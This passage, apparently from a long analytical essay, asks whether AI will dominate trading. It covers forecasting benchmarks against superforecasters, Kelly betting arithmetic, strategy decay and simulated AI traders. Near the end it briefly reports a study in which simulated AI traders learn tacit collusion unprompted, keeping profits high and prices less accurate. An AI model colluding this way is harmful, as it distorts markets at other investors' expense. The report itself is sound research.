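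Part of the rise came from fixes to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Correct answers to the faulty problems could have been marked wrong. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version. This probably does not explain its models' scores, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it had not seen.

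Forecasts for FrontierMath Tier 4 were good over a few months and poor over longer periods. At one point traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10% and 20% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% in November 2025. Epoch AI had written on its website that AI might take decades to solve some of the problems, but AI solved the last one after 14 months.

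Tier 4 differs from the other contests because no human champion competes in it, so a score of 97.6% does not by itself establish dominance. The score also does not mean that a model can settle any question in the field. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Solving two is still notable because no mathematician had done so, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions.

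### Which features went with a fast takeover

The time from amateur or typical competitor to the top was 21 years in chess on ordinary computers, more than 30 in Go if one starts from beginners, and less than four in programming. Poker has no comparable rating history, but Brown and Sandholm describe rapid progress over the two decades before Pluribus. The contests also differ in what they demand of a player:

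| Contest | Fixed rules | Cheap practice by self-play | Hidden information | Role of luck | Opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, on modern computers | No | Very small | Yes |
| Go | Yes | Yes, on modern computers | No | Very small | Yes |
| Two-player poker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large, but averages out | Yes |
| Six-player poker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large, but averages out | Yes |
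| Competitive programming | Yes | No, but a computer checks each answer | No | Small | No |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | No, but a computer checks each answer | No | Small | No |
| Trading | For exchanges, but not for what moves prices | No | Yes | Large and hard to remove | Yes, and new rivals can enter |

Hidden information and luck make poker harder to program, but people did not stay ahead of machines in poker for longer than in chess or Go. Every contest that machines won had fixed rules, so fixed rules cannot explain why machines won some faster than others. The best candidate explanation is how easily a program can practice and get an exact score. A poker program can play billions of hands against itself, with an exact count of the chips won or lost in each. A programming or mathematics model has no opponent, but it can attempt large numbers of problems and learn from which answers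 were right.

Much of the 40-year wait for Deep Blue was for faster computers, so chess is a weaker counterexample than it looks. A program could in principle have played against itself in 1957, but computers were then far too slow for it to learn much from the games. A contest that begins today would not have to repeat that wait.

This argument rests on only a few cases from different periods. Machines overtook people fastest in programming and mathematics, but they did so most recently, when laboratories had far more money and computing power. The table omits contests that machines never won, such as Angry Birds in the 2016 survey, so takeovers look more certain than they are. Easy access to practice through self-play does not guarantee dominance either. Programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 learned partly through self-play and beat top players, but people who gained experience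 against them learned to win, as Brown and Sandholm point out in their paper on Pluribus.

### What still separates trading from poker

Poker is the best argument that hidden information and luck will not protect human traders. When Brown and Sandholm presented Libratus, they listed finance among the activities that involve hidden information. Poker still differs from trading in four ways, and the first seems the most important.

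A poker program can practise on simulated hands that are as good as real ones, because the rules and the deck fully define the game. A simulated market also needs simulated traders, companies and central banks, and a program that learns to beat them may only have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Real price history avoids this problem, but there is only one history to learn from, and it doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to the program's own orders.

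Two-player poker also has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. It is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Libratus aimed to approximate this strategy and profited when its opponents made mistakes, so it had little need to predict them. The guarantee disappears with three or more players, but Pluribus won anyway, which suggests that AI may not need such a guarantee to succeed in markets. However, Pluribus played a game with fixed rules, using a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents. A fixed trading strategy can stop working when the economy changes or other traders copy it.

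Luck is also easier to remove from poker results than from trading results. AIVAT works because the odds of drawing each card are known and the program can show how it would have played any other hand. Nobody knows the true odds that a share will rise tomorrow, so a forecaster needs a much longer record to recognise a superhuman trader than a superhuman poker player.

The professionals who faced Libratus had agreed to play 120,000 hands, but a trader who keeps losing to a machine can leave the market. The rivals who stay may be using AI to improve too.

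Language models may weaken the first of these objections. *PokerSkill* reports that they can play poker at expert level without training for the game, so a general model may not need millions of practice hands. Poker is a favourable case, however, because people have written down much good advice about it, and that advice stays true as long as the rules don't change. Useful knowledge about markets is more often secret, and it goes out of date.

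Some kinds of trading are closer to games such as chess and Go than others. A market maker can complete thousands of trades a day and learn within seconds whether each price was a good one, while a macro trader may make a few large bets a year and wait months for the results. If the speed and precision of feedback determine how soon AI dominates, it should dominate market making well before macro trading. High-frequency trading fits this order, although machines won there largely through speed. In chess, Go and two-player poker, machines went from a serious match against the best humans to a clear win in less than two years. Trading has no public match of that kind from which to measure.

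## Extending a trend line to the date AI matches the best human forecasters

Much of trading is estimating how likely events are, and a public record compares AI with very good human forecasters at this skill. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used that record to project that AI would match those forecasters in about November 2026. That month has passed, so anyone can check the projection against what happened.

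### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that rules out leakage by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks a program draws a new set of questions, currently 500, and AI systems give a probability for each.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which the program generates from templates and public statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. The other half are market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from the betting site Polymarket and from three platforms where people mostly don't bet real money: Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On the main leaderboard, entrants may use any tools, and they see each market question's price from about ten days before forecasts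 are due.

ForecastBench's human standard is the median forecast of about 40 superforecasters on each of 200 questions they answered in July 2024. In the first results, this median had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public, according to conference slides from ForecastBench (2025). The best AI models at the time did about as well as the public.

Later models answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so their raw scores are not comparable with the superforecasters'. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, using a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

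adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose a model gives 70% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.09. If the market price was 60%, the difficulty is 0.16 and the model's score is 0.07 better than the market's. If the price was 90%, the difficulty is 0.01 and the model's score is 0.08 worse. Dataset questions have no market price, so a regression estimates their difficulty from how well different forecasters did on them.

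### The line and its crossing date

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, compared the leading models' adjusted scores with their release dates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters scored 0.081. The leading models improved by about 0.016 a year, and a straight line extended at that rate reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

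The simplest version of the calculation divides the remaining gap by the yearly improvement:

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

Counting 1.25 years from GPT-4.5's release gives about May 2026, six months before the published date of November 2026. The dates differ because the institute extended a line fitted to the leading models as a group. Working back from November 2026 puts that line at about 0.109 when GPT-4.5 came out, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend.

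Small errors can also shift the date by months. If the true rate of improvement were 0.012 a year, closing the same gap would take 20 months instead of 15. An error of 0.01 in the superforecasters' score would shift the crossing by more than seven months. The line must also flatten eventually, because it would otherwise reach a perfect score about five years after parity, and nobody can perfectly predict events that depend partly on chance. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that progress might slow near the human level.

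The separate projected dates are June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both are earlier than the combined date, probably because the combined line required one model to be good at both kinds of question, while different models led on each. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions.

The market line had a worse problem, because it partly measures how much models copy the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and on 26 of 122 questions its forecast matched the market price exactly.

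Three months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, updated the projection with new entries, including ones from xAI and the forecasting company Cassi. The gap had shrunk to 0.017. The combined date stayed at November 2026, with a slightly narrower interval, but the date for market questions moved five months later, to August.

Other people expected a longer wait. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports these figures in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and adds that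 many respondents thought an early AI win would mean little.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

| Questions | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in January 2026 | Outcome |
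|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI drew level in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | Cassi moved ahead in late June 2026 |
| Both combined | November 2026 | November 2026 | "Likely" parity, announced in July 2026 |

For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high mean that the data do not show a difference in accuracy, but one may still exist, because a test with few questions can miss even a large difference.

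Metaculus offers a better check, because it still pits AI against people on the same new questions. It runs regular tournaments for forecasting bots and asks ten of its most accurate users, called Pros, to answer some of the questions. The Pros can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots cannot see. Metaculus then compares the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

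100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, report these averages:

| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
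|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros still led in spring and summer, but by so little that luck could easily explain the lead. The spring result came from 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots could have been slightly better.

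Extrapolating the trend from the first four tournaments would have failed badly. A straight line through their scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter and predicts a score of about −30 for spring 2026. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 10 points, enough to hide any improvement. ForecastBench had the advantage of more questions and a constant human score.

The bots look weaker in the individual results than in the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Mantic, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, came fourth among 173 bots in the spring tournament. On the questions that people also answered, its bot came 19th in Metaculus's joint ranking, behind all ten Pros. It then did much better in the public Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that it was fifth in the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, when bots held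 five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of Mantic's competitors, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### Is the human standard fair?

Good Judgment replied to the July announcement within about a week. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving machines with people who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in a typical job for a client, and that AI developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them.

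The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main point is sound. The AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the market questions, tested whether the adjustment overstated the superforecasters' performance because they happened to get questions on which markets are easy to beat. Correcting for their mix of questions improved their score by only 0.0006.

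ForecastBench may also be too hard on AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's original post pointed out that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members. Cassi and some other entrants have since reduced this handicap by combining several models.

Much of Good Judgment's objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, because the Pros are current, share their reasoning and face the same questions as the bots. *Not So Fast* itself cited Metaculus as evidence that people still led "by a large margin". That was true of the results available in July, but the much closer spring result appeared in September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

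The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, but he still relied on the July announcement for ForecastBench.

### Scoring the November 2026 forecast

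The original forecast was that AI would match the superforecasters on ForecastBench. If that means statistical parity, the forecast came true about four months early and well inside its interval. A line crossing is a stricter standard because it requires the AI's score to equal the superforecasters' score. The superforecasters' median was still in the top row of the table the institute posted in July, which de Neufville reproduces.

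The gap between these standards is large because the human score is uncertain. Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on 57 resolved market questions. The 95% interval for their market score is 0.034 wide, which is about as much as AI is projected to improve in two years. A system could therefore be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters well before it matched their score.

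Someone who accepts tests on past questions could even date parity to before the interval starts. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on the original July 2024 questions. But the answers to many of those questions were already known, and leaked answers could have helped the system. A Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, cites this risk as a reason to distrust such results.

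The fairest grade for the forecast is a provisional hit. The Metaculus results independently support that grade, and the straight line did much better than Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years. It also looks better than the survey medians, although the survey asked when AI would beat the human score, which is harder than matching it. If the superforecasters clearly win the new round, the forecast will be unresolved rather than wrong, because its interval runs until January 2028. A 25-month interval around a date only 13 months away made the prediction fairly safe, so its success should raise confidence in trend lines only a little.

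### Beating people and beating the price

A trader has to be more accurate than the market price, whether or not other people are. Dominus tested which of 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had achieved this by 11 August 2026. It compared each entry's errors on those questions with the market price's errors, then resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much the result might depend on luck.

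Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. The correction matters because an entry with no real advantage still has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat the price at the usual 95% level. By Dominus's count, about 90 entries might really have been level with the price, so luck alone should produce about two apparent winners. There were exactly two:

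| Forecaster | Brier score relative to the price | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on market questions, presumably including many of those in the analysis. Cassi may well have a real advantage, but new questions would test this better.

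Dominus describes the target as the price the forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Even the older price matched or beat 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard. The newer price is the right standard for trading because nobody can buy at a price from ten days ago.

The institute's own basic models show how much of a good score can come from the market price. Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without market prices these models typically scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always answering 50%. With prices they scored 68.1, but submitting the prices unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes made the forecasts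 worse.

Cassi uses the market price more selectively. When its forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the disagreement and may revise the forecast. Bastani and colleagues reported that this step improved the Brier score of an earlier version by nearly 0.01.

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still contain information the price lacks. Vaticinus Research, a small developer of forecasting systems, measured this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a model's forecast and checked how much the prediction improved. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, adding a typical model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised that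 probability by about 9%, though this figure comes from a single round. Most of the AI entries were models without special research tools. Systems that do their own research did slightly better, but Vaticinus considers that evidence fragile.

The Financial Times ran a similar comparison on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which matter to almost every macro trader. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper tested decisions since November 2024 and tried to keep later information from the AI system. The system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations show that this was because it drew on market prices. Before the April 2026 meeting, for example, it relied heavily on trackers of those prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a rate cut, while the probability implied by the market was in the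 low 90s in percentage terms and the AI's was at one point below 90%.

The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers at most 14. The AI's forecasts were reconstructed afterwards, while the superforecasters made theirs live. The test is reasonable evidence that the AI followed the market, but weak evidence that superforecasters reliably beat the market.

A more recent human win is just as fragile. Superforecasters' predictions on the eve of the November 2026 elections beat Polymarket's across 16 US Senate races, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was undecided at the time, but the superforecasters led either way. About three quarters of their lead came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they gave the winning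 Democrats higher odds than the market did. If polls underestimated Democrats nationally, those three results share a cause and are closer to one independent success than three.

### What a trend line can carry over to trading

The November 2026 projection had favourable conditions, because AI trailed the best human forecasters by little more than a year's progress, each round had hundreds of questions, and the human score was fixed. In trading, the target moves because prices become more accurate when rivals get better models, so a trend line that reaches the accuracy of last year's prices may still fall short of the current level.

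The measure also has to mean the same thing at both ends of the trend line, and even ForecastBench's published index fails this test. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts had not changed, because newer questions were harder and the index is scaled to the average difficulty. Dominus shows that their score relative to the market price stayed at −0.017 throughout. Raw trading returns are also hard to compare across years because they depend on how the whole market did.

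Skill at yes-or-no questions may not carry over to everything a trader needs to predict. Traders often need to answer conditional questions, such as how bond prices would react if the Fed cut rates. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year before November 2026 that AI did significantly worse on these questions, and experts there thought it was still behind top superforecasters. AI may have less trouble with numerical questions. The bots outscored the Pros on these in Metaculus's spring tournament, but there were only 27 such questions.

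ForecastBench and Metaculus together support the claim that AI can now give a trader probabilities about as good as a strong team of human forecasters would, and much faster. Estimating when AI will dominate trading would require a different trend line, one showing how much the best systems beat the current price each year. In Vaticinus, that line mostly covers ordinary models and is flat or slightly falling, so it never reaches the superforecasters. Cassi's result suggests that a specialised system might be well above that line, but one result is not enough to establish a trend.

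## Why a more capable trader may not earn more

A stronger chess program wins more games against the same opponent. A trader makes money by forecasting more accurately than the market price, so a trader whose forecasts improve will earn nothing extra if the price becomes more accurate by the same amount.

### From a better forecast to profit

In 1956 the engineer John Kelly worked out how fast a gambler with good information can grow their money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents his formula as background to a football-betting test in which every AI model lost money on average.

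Suppose one contract pays $1 if an event happens, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and each costs 50 cents. The true chance of the event is 55%, and a trader estimates it at 53%. Kelly's rule is to divide the whole bankroll in proportion to the estimated probabilities, so out of $100 the trader spends $53 on "yes" and $47 on "no". Each dollar buys two contracts, which leaves the trader with $106 if the event happens and $94 if it doesn't. Keeping $94 in cash and betting $6 at even odds would give the same result.

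In general, let p* be the true probabilities, p the trader's estimates and q the probabilities implied by market prices. If outcome x occurs, the bankroll is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). Because gains and losses compound, the long-run growth rate g is the average logarithm of these multipliers:

g = Σ p*(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)]

The logarithm can be split into two parts, ln(p*/q) − ln(p*/p). Averaging each part gives

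g = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(a‖b) = Σ a(x) ln[a(x) / b(x)]. It measures how far the probabilities b are from the probabilities a, and it is zero only when they are identical. Growth is therefore the market's error minus the trader's error. In the example,

g = 0.55 ln(0.53/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.47/0.50) ≈ 0.0042

or 0.42% per bet, which would typically turn $100 into about $152 after 100 bets. The market's error is worth 0.50% and the trader's own error costs 0.08%. The table shows what happens if the market improves.

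| Trader's estimate | Market's estimate | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | +0.42% |
| 53% | 54% | −0.06% |
| 54.5% | 54% | +0.015% |
| 55% (exactly right) | 54% | +0.02% |

In the second row, the trader is as skilled as before but loses money. In the third, the trader has cut their error from 2 points to half a point, yet earns less than a twentieth of the original growth. In the last row, even a trader with perfect knowledge earns only 0.02%, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the market's error. When that error falls from 5 points to 1, about 96% of the possible growth disappears.

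Overconfidence can also make a trader who uses the Kelly formula lose money. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance, the trader estimates 60%, and the true chance is 55%. The trader is right about the direction, but bets $20 of every $100 and slowly loses money. Betting half as much would have earned 0.50% per bet. Bill Benter, who made his money on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason, according to Grady and colleagues.

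Trading costs reduce growth further. If each contract costs 51 cents instead of 50, the trader with the 53% estimate can expect growth of 0.24% under Kelly's rule, down from 0.42%.

### Who pays for the profit

Better forecasts cannot make every trader beat the market. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active ones, meaning everyone else. Suppose passive investors own 40% of a market that returns 8%. They earn 8%, so the active investors who own the other 60% must also average 8% before costs. If AI funds own 20% of the market and earn 11%, the remaining active investors average only 6.5%. If AI funds later manage all the active money, they will average 8% before costs, however good their models are.

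In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) objects that this argument assumes a market whose contents never change. Index funds have to trade when companies issue shares or when a stock joins the index, and active investors can buy the shares first and sell them to the funds at a higher price. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, but the objection is correct.

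Sharpe's active group also includes traders who do not trade on information, such as a pension fund hedging its liabilities or a central bank steering its currency. Skilled traders as a group can profit from them. AI funds could therefore make money for a long time without beating one another, but only as much as other investors lose to them.

Competition should not remove all of this profit, because some must remain to cover the cost of information. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) restates a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then stop reflecting its findings.

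The argument also suggests that trading profits can fall when information becomes cheaper for everyone. If analysing a company costs $1 million a year and brings in $3 million of trading profit, other firms will do the same analysis until the profit for each is close to $1 million. If AI then cuts the cost to $50,000 for everyone, more firms will enter and the profit can fall towards $50,000. A firm with lower costs than its rivals keeps the difference, but a cheap model available to everyone gives no firm that advantage.

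### How strategies fade and fill up

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 patterns in share returns before and after researchers published them. For each pattern, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month over the period the original researchers studied. Returns were 26% lower than in that original period between its end and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

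Luck in the original data can explain at most the 26% drop, since some traders probably knew of the patterns before publication and had already lowered returns by trading on them. The other 32 points are a minimum estimate of how much investors lowered returns by trading on the published research. Returns fell less where trading on the pattern was expensive, as with shares that are hard to sell quickly. The patterns still kept about 42% of their original return over an average of 13 years after publication. The data end in 2013, long before an LLM could read the papers and write the trading code.

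Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found a faster decline in a strategy based on an LLM. They had GPT-4 judge whether each headline was good or bad for a company, then simulated buying after good news and selling short after bad news. The later, updated version of their paper gives the strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio before trading costs:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
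|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

The strategy's performance fell even though GPT-4 did not get worse at reading headlines, so something in the market must have changed, unless the early figures were partly luck. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices reacted more fully to news as investors adopted LLMs. This cannot explain the first and largest drop, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The later drops fit the explanation better, but the strategy could also have been fading for other reasons.

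A strategy's returns can also shrink without any imitators, because large orders push up the price the trader pays and push down the price they receive. A larger fund can still make more profit at a lower return. A fund that earns 30% on $10 million makes $3 million, while a fund that earns 3% on $1 billion makes $30 million. Clients move money into successful funds until the extra return is gone, an argument that Meng and Chen credit to the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green. A skilled manager may therefore have no alpha because the fund has grown too large.

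Studies disagree about how quickly trading costs erode a strategy's profit as investors put more money into it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews one study in which these costs took an especially large share of the profit from strategies that trade often. Another, based on an institution's actual trades, found that some styles of investing had lower costs and could absorb more money than pessimistic estimates had implied. Both can be right, because the cost depends on the market and on the size and urgency of the order.

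### AI traders that learn together

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulates a market in which AI traders learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that bring higher rewards. The market is modelled on ten US companies, including IBM and Coca-Cola. Most shares belong to an ordinary investor whose behaviour matches real investors' holdings. This investor's demand depends on company features, such as profitability, and on moods that can't be observed directly. These features and moods tend to return to their averages, so returns are partly predictable.

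In each period, an AI trader sees the company's features and an indicator based on the share price, then decides how much of its wealth to hold in the shares. Its order moves the price, and it learns from the return it earns. During training it chooses its holdings at random to discover what works. Gufler and colleagues tested the trained traders on new simulated data and compared them with perfectly rational traders who know how the market works.

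| Number of traders | Their combined wealth, as a share of the company's market value | Rational traders' return per period | AI traders' return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

The rational traders have perfect skill, so their results show the limit on what more capital alone can earn. With one trader, ten times as much money earns less than five times the profit.

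AI traders also interfere with one another's learning. While they train together, each one's random orders move the price, and the others cannot tell these movements from useful signals. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader beside rational rivals instead, then tested it against the same AI opponents as before. With five traders and 10% of the company's value, it ended each period with about 2.8% more money than an AI trader trained beside other AI traders.

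A second calculation suggests that rivals' experiments explain the smaller part of the loss. In the same case, AI traders earned 3.0 points less than rational ones. The rivals' random orders during training lowered their earnings by 1.0 point, and the difficulty of learning a good response even to rivals that had stopped experimenting lowered them by another 2.9. The AI opponents' own mistakes raised their earnings by 0.9. A better learning method might therefore recover much of the loss.

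Prices became more accurate even where the AI traders lost money. Without the AI traders, 87% of the variation in returns was unpredictable from public information. With five of them and 10% of the company's value, that share rose to about 92%, leaving less for anyone to predict.

Real firms train mostly on past data and do not place random orders worth a tenth of a company, so Gufler and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may overstate how much learning happens in live markets. But they argue that a weaker version of the effect remains, because firms regularly retrain their models on prices that rivals' models have influenced.

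### AI traders that learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented at a July 2026 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), derives its results by mathematical proof instead of simulation. It models a market for one asset, whose true value is different in each round. Each human trader gets a private but imperfect clue to the value. The least sophisticated humans use only their own clue, while the most sophisticated also work out what the price reveals about other people's clues. AI traders get no clues and learn from their profits how much to buy at each price. Other people trade at random, which makes the price less informative.

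The AI traders all end up with the same rule, the best one available to someone who knows only the price. Three forces then limit their profits:

1. Humans have private information that the AI traders lack.
2. Sophisticated humans know that AI traders learn from prices, so they trade less aggressively to give less away.
3. Because AI traders follow the same rule, they buy and sell together and move the price against themselves. As their number grows, the profit of each one falls towards zero.

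AI can still beat the least sophisticated humans under some conditions. In the main numerical example, the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. These humans always win if random trading has a standard deviation above 0.30, because prices are too noisy. Below 0.15, AI wins if the private clues are of medium quality. Very good clues give the humans too large an advantage, and very poor ones put too little information into the price for AI to learn from.

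The model also implies that the most sophisticated humans always beat AI, but this depends heavily on the assumption that only humans have private information. That assumption is meant to isolate what can be learned from prices. A real AI fund can read company filings or buy satellite images, so the result is poor evidence that human traders are safe.

The crowding result is more relevant to forecasting because it concerns how AI traders affect one another. However, real AI funds may not behave alike. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other funds, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

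### How a large lead could last

A firm far ahead of its rivals would face much less crowding. In Kelly's formula, its growth stays high as long as the market's error stays large, and rivals can reduce that error only if they find the same information. A firm with exclusive data could keep its advantage as long as nobody else gets it. A firm that is always slightly faster can trade at the old price each time news arrives, even if its rivals understand the news equally well.

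Mollick's argument for secrecy applies to such a firm. Zhu and Cai found no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting profits after costs. They noted, however, that a private strategy might do so, and that publishing its record could destroy it. Renaissance is the usual example of a firm with a long-lasting edge. Secrecy can't fully protect an edge, because a firm's own trades push prices towards its forecasts. The firm can slow this by trading less, but then it earns less.

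Before 2017, AI hedge funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds, or roughly 6 points a year. After that, their lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for the funds that had adopted AI early. Chen and colleagues counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description said so, which probably leaves out some of the most secretive firms. Some of the rivals that caught up may also have used AI without disclosing it.

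Generative AI may have opened another gap between firms. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than non-users after adjusting for risk, and attributes the gain to the funds' AI staff. An earlier version of the study found no significant gain for smaller and younger hedge funds. If these findings are right, buying access to a model is not enough to raise returns, and firms with the best staff could stay ahead even when everyone can use the same model.

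Several AI traders might also keep profits high by competing less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simulated AI traders could learn to do this without communicating or being told to. In one version, each trader holds back as long as prices suggest that the others are doing the same, and trades aggressively if the others seem to have stopped. Profits stay above the competitive level and prices become less accurate.

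The traders in Gufler and colleagues' simulation cannot react to past trades, so they cannot behave this way. The two simulations therefore do not contradict each other. Which is closer to a real market depends on whether a few AI firms can recognise one another's behaviour from prices that also reflect many other traders' orders.

### What profit reveals about capability

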